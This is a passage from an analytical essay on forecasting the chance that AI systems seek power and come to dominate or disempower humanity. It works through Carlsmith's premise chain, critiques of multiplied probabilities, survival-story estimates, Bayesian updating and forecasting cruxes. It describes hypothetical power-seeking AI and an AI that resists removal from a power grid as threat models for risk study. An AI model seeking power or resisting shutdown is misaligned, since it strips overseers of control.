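The best-known estimate of this kind covers a narrower danger. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that by 2070 people will permanently lose power to AI systems that seek it against their wishes. These systems would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They would also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Carlsmith split the argument into premises and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

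| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
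| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He was least sure of the third premise. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and training heavily against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve that. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas' worth, is far short of the defeat of humanity, and that accidents on that scale might provoke bans and treaties. In May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

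The sixth premise doesn't apply to the question of dominance, because it concerns whether the loss of power would be bad. The other five give 5.4%, which is 65% for something like B multiplied by 8.3%. The 8.3% covers seizure and whatever part of gradual disempowerment involves machines that seek power. The estimate leaves out handover because Carlsmith was concerned only with disempowerment that people do not choose, and thought that sharing power with AI on purpose might turn out to be right.

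The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. A reader who assigns them a joint probability of 95%, instead of 52%, and keeps his other numbers gets a 9.9% probability of the loss of power.

### Whether long chains give low answers

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI disaster, thought Carlsmith's 5% was far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a three-premise version of the argument. Carlsmith had given the premises 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

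Part of this is disagreement about how hard AI is to control, but Soares also objected to the method. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they avoid giving any premise a probability near 100%. Giving every step 50% produces 12.5% for a three-step argument and 1.6% for a six-step one, whatever the argument is about. The answer therefore depends on which side has to list the steps. Soares illustrated this with an argument for survival that requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Multiplying his example probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which were not his own estimates, gives humanity a 22.5% chance of survival.

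Carlsmith replied that multiplying probabilities is right when a claim requires many things to happen, such as a shark eating you while lightning strikes you, just after you win the lottery. It suits the survival chain less well, because humanity might survive with less than 20 years' warning, or with a mediocre research community and some luck. He also thought three steps were close to the minimum, since AI has to arrive, controlling it has to be hard, and people have to fail.

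Carlsmith makes the stronger case on whether to multiply the premises' probabilities, and Soares has a good point about how people do it. Carlsmith's six-step and three-step versions both give about 5%, but that is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. A better check is to estimate each premise while imagining in detail that all the earlier ones have come true. By the fifth premise, companies have built machines that seek power and released them anyway, and the machines have caused a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world have already failed several times, which is a reason to expect them to fail again.

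If failures share a cause, a forecaster who multiplies their probabilities as though they were independent will get too low an estimate. Suppose a takeover requires both engineers and governments to fail. A forecaster thinks each has either a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, can't tell which, and so gives each 50%. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 25%. But if one fact, such as how careful people generally are, determines whether both chances are 10% or both are 90%, the chance of a takeover is either 1% or 81%, which averages to 41%. Carlsmith suggested the speed of AI progress and the general competence of civilisation as possible shared causes. He doubted that the technical difficulty of controlling AI has much to do with when AI arrives or how well people respond.

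In the unrelated version of the example, the four equally likely combinations give chances of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so the chance is 9% or less three times out of four, although the average is 25%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, applied this reasoning about multiplied uncertainties to Carlsmith's premises, much as Sandberg and colleagues had done with the Drake equation. He put the best estimate of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI at about 1.6% and thought it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. He considers averages misleading here, but anyone who has to bet, or to decide how much to spend on prevention, needs the average, because most of the danger in the example comes from the one combination in four where the chance is 81%.

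### Counting the ways to stay in charge

Another method starts from the good outcomes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research, and the ban holds.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
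- Oversight: some AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, since a disaster has to pass through a hole in every one. The chance of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They calculate this using the estimates of several imaginary people.

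| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is probably at least 5%. If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a technical barrier or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, that leaves a 20% chance that it does. The risk is then below 5% only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of preventing catastrophe. The paper argues that each way of surviving faces a serious obstacle. A ban, for example, would have to hold everywhere for thousands of years while every country had a reason to break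 it.

The method has the bias that Soares complained of, but in reverse. Someone reluctant to assign a high probability to any way of surviving will end up with a high estimate of the chance of destruction. Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, argued that any list of ways to survive or ways to be destroyed will be incomplete, so the first gives an upper bound on the risk and the second a lower bound. He recommended using both, and pointed out that if the lower bound came out above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that their overestimate was large. They wrote that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, the real reason will usually be on the list.

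In practice, the bounds on AI risk are hard to compare. Carlsmith's 5% covers the period to 2070, while the survival stories cover millennia, so his estimate and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are not bounds on the same probability.

Humanity could also survive without staying in charge. Cappelen and colleagues do not count it as destruction if AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives, and an AI with kind goals might well rule this way. The moderate optimist gives a 25% chance that both plateaus fail and a 12.5% chance overall that alignment then saves humanity. If AI rules in half of the futures where alignment saves humanity, its total chance of dominance is 12.5%, twice the 6.25% chance of destruction. Dung's main example of a missing survival story also leaves room for AI dominance. He imagines many superhuman systems, some completely outside human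 control, that stop one another from taking over. People would survive, but machines could still make the important decisions.

### Moving the estimate with evidence

A forecaster should update an estimate by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio of the new evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if AI becomes dominant than if it does not.

For example, eight of the signs of control from 2026 came with rough ratios, from 1.5 for the difficulty of predicting how models will behave down to 0.76 for companies' willingness to hold models back and let assessors in. Their product is almost exactly 2. This would raise the sceptical estimate from 3.3% to 6.4% and the concerned estimate from 47% to 64%, if those estimates did not already take the eight signs into account.

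That is probably too much. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent given the outcome, but several of them have the same cause, the race between companies, so the calculation counts it more than once. With a combined ratio of 1.5, the two estimates would become 4.9% and 57%.

Evidence of this strength cannot bring the two people to agreement. To reach even odds, the sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 29. Ordinary developments won't provide that, but a rare event might. For example, a government might find a dangerous fault in an AI that ran its power grid, try to remove the system and fail. That would be enough if it had a 1% chance of happening in a world where people keep control and a 29% chance in one where they lose it.

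### What would change forecasters' minds

Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance how a piece of evidence would change their estimates. If the answer to a question would bring two sides closer together, that question is a crux of their disagreement.

METR ran a small pilot of this kind with the Forecasting Research Institute soon after GPT-5 came out in 2025. Eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. The pilot measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a model is trained with twice the computing power and its methods need half as much for the same result, the gain is fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from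 2018 to 2024.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Researchers then asked both groups what probability they would give if tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The superforecasters' change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, though a ratio calculated from group medians may not match any individual's.

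This would close most of the gap, and we may soon see whether the condition is met. Forecasters who would raise their estimates if it is met should also lower them if it isn't. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For example, a superforecaster at 8% who gives the month-long milestone a 30% chance, and would move to 18% if it were met, should drop to about 3.7% if it is missed.

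Results that people already expect make poor cruxes. Both groups said that superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would barely change their estimates, since many of them already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

The pilot found no crux for the larger disagreement. It asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a greater chance of disasters on the scale of Covid. The superforecasters' medians were under 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were over 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change everything, while many superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to limit the effects. Eighteen people are too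 small a sample to show much about experts in general, but the pattern matches the two worked estimates, where most of the disagreement remained despite agreement about what AI can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute had met the same obstacle when it brought worried specialists and sceptical forecasters together. Many of their disagreements came from broad differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The two sides were closer on whether AI would harm people in the longer run. If they disagree partly about how often the world changes abruptly, no single test of an AI model is likely to settle the dispute.

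### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they describe three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but no past event resembles humans losing control to AI. A forecaster can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they work out how often large asteroids hit from how often small ones do, but no theory connects progress in AI with the loss of control. Or a forecaster can rely on personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

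Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, whose participants had months to persuade one another. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Only a quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons people gave and found speculation that anyone might offer, without "any special knowledge, evidence, or models".

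A good track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. A judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of telling from their scores which is better. A forecaster can therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have excellent scores for a lifetime. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates run too high, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting.

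These objections are persuasive against treating 5% as a measurement, but less so against using numbers at all, because the alternative is to make the same kind of estimate in vaguer words. A minister who calls the danger negligible and acts on that has made an estimate, with no better reference class than anyone else's. Carlsmith similarly says that our actions express bets about the future whether or not we make forecasts. Stating the number in parts gives critics specific claims to dispute. By comparing probabilities premise by premise, Soares and Carlsmith found out how much of their dispute was about the difficulty of control.

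The two sides also agree on more than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or an aid to private decisions. Sarma and colleagues agree that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against, and advise officials not to optimise around any single figure. They suggest using forecasts as defence planners use scenarios, to prepare for plausible, serious events without first agreeing how probable they are. They would also rather ask how different policies change the odds, since an official cannot decide what to do from a 20% estimate alone.

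The objection weakens estimates of whether AI will become dominant at all far more than estimates of whether AI, rather than aliens, will. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would believe them if they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody should believe that, because Earth's long history without a visible alien takeover is strong evidence against it. We have no such record for machines cleverer than their makers. The comparison with aliens still holds, because it depends only on judging that AI's chance is not millions of times smaller than most people think.

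### Ranges, model error and time limits

A single figure doesn't show how unstable these estimates are. When Carlsmith used low and high probabilities for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

A forecaster who can't choose between two sets of inputs should average the results, weighted by how much they believe each. Weighting the sceptical and concerned estimates equally gives 25%. Someone 90% sure that the sceptic is right still gets 7.7%, more than twice the sceptic's figure, because a tenth of the concerned estimate is larger than nine tenths of the sceptical one. A very low estimate is therefore hard to justify unless the forecaster is also very sure of the reasoning behind it.

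The same thing happens when the whole formula might be wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the formula leaves out something essential, and in that case would fall back on a rough estimate of 30%. An answer of 1% from the formula then becomes 3.9%, and an answer of 90% becomes 84%. Doubt about the formula moves both very low and very high estimates towards the middle, and it changes the low ones by a larger factor. The 30% is itself a guess, and a forecaster who falls back on 2% instead would move only from 1% to 1.1%.

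The time limit can matter as much as any of this. Carlsmith chose 2070 to remind readers that they or their children could live to see the result, and he expected later dates to give higher figures. The sceptic's 3.3% by 2100 equals a constant risk of about 0.05% a year. If that rate never changed, the chance of AI dominance within a thousand years would be 37%.

The rate may not stay steady. It could fall, because people who have kept control of superior machines for a century may have learned how to go on doing so. If it halved in each century after 2100, the sceptic's chance that AI ever becomes dominant would be about 8%. The rate could also rise, as machines improve and people forget how to manage without them. So the sceptic's estimate for "ever" depends almost entirely on whether human control tends to become more or less secure the longer it lasts.
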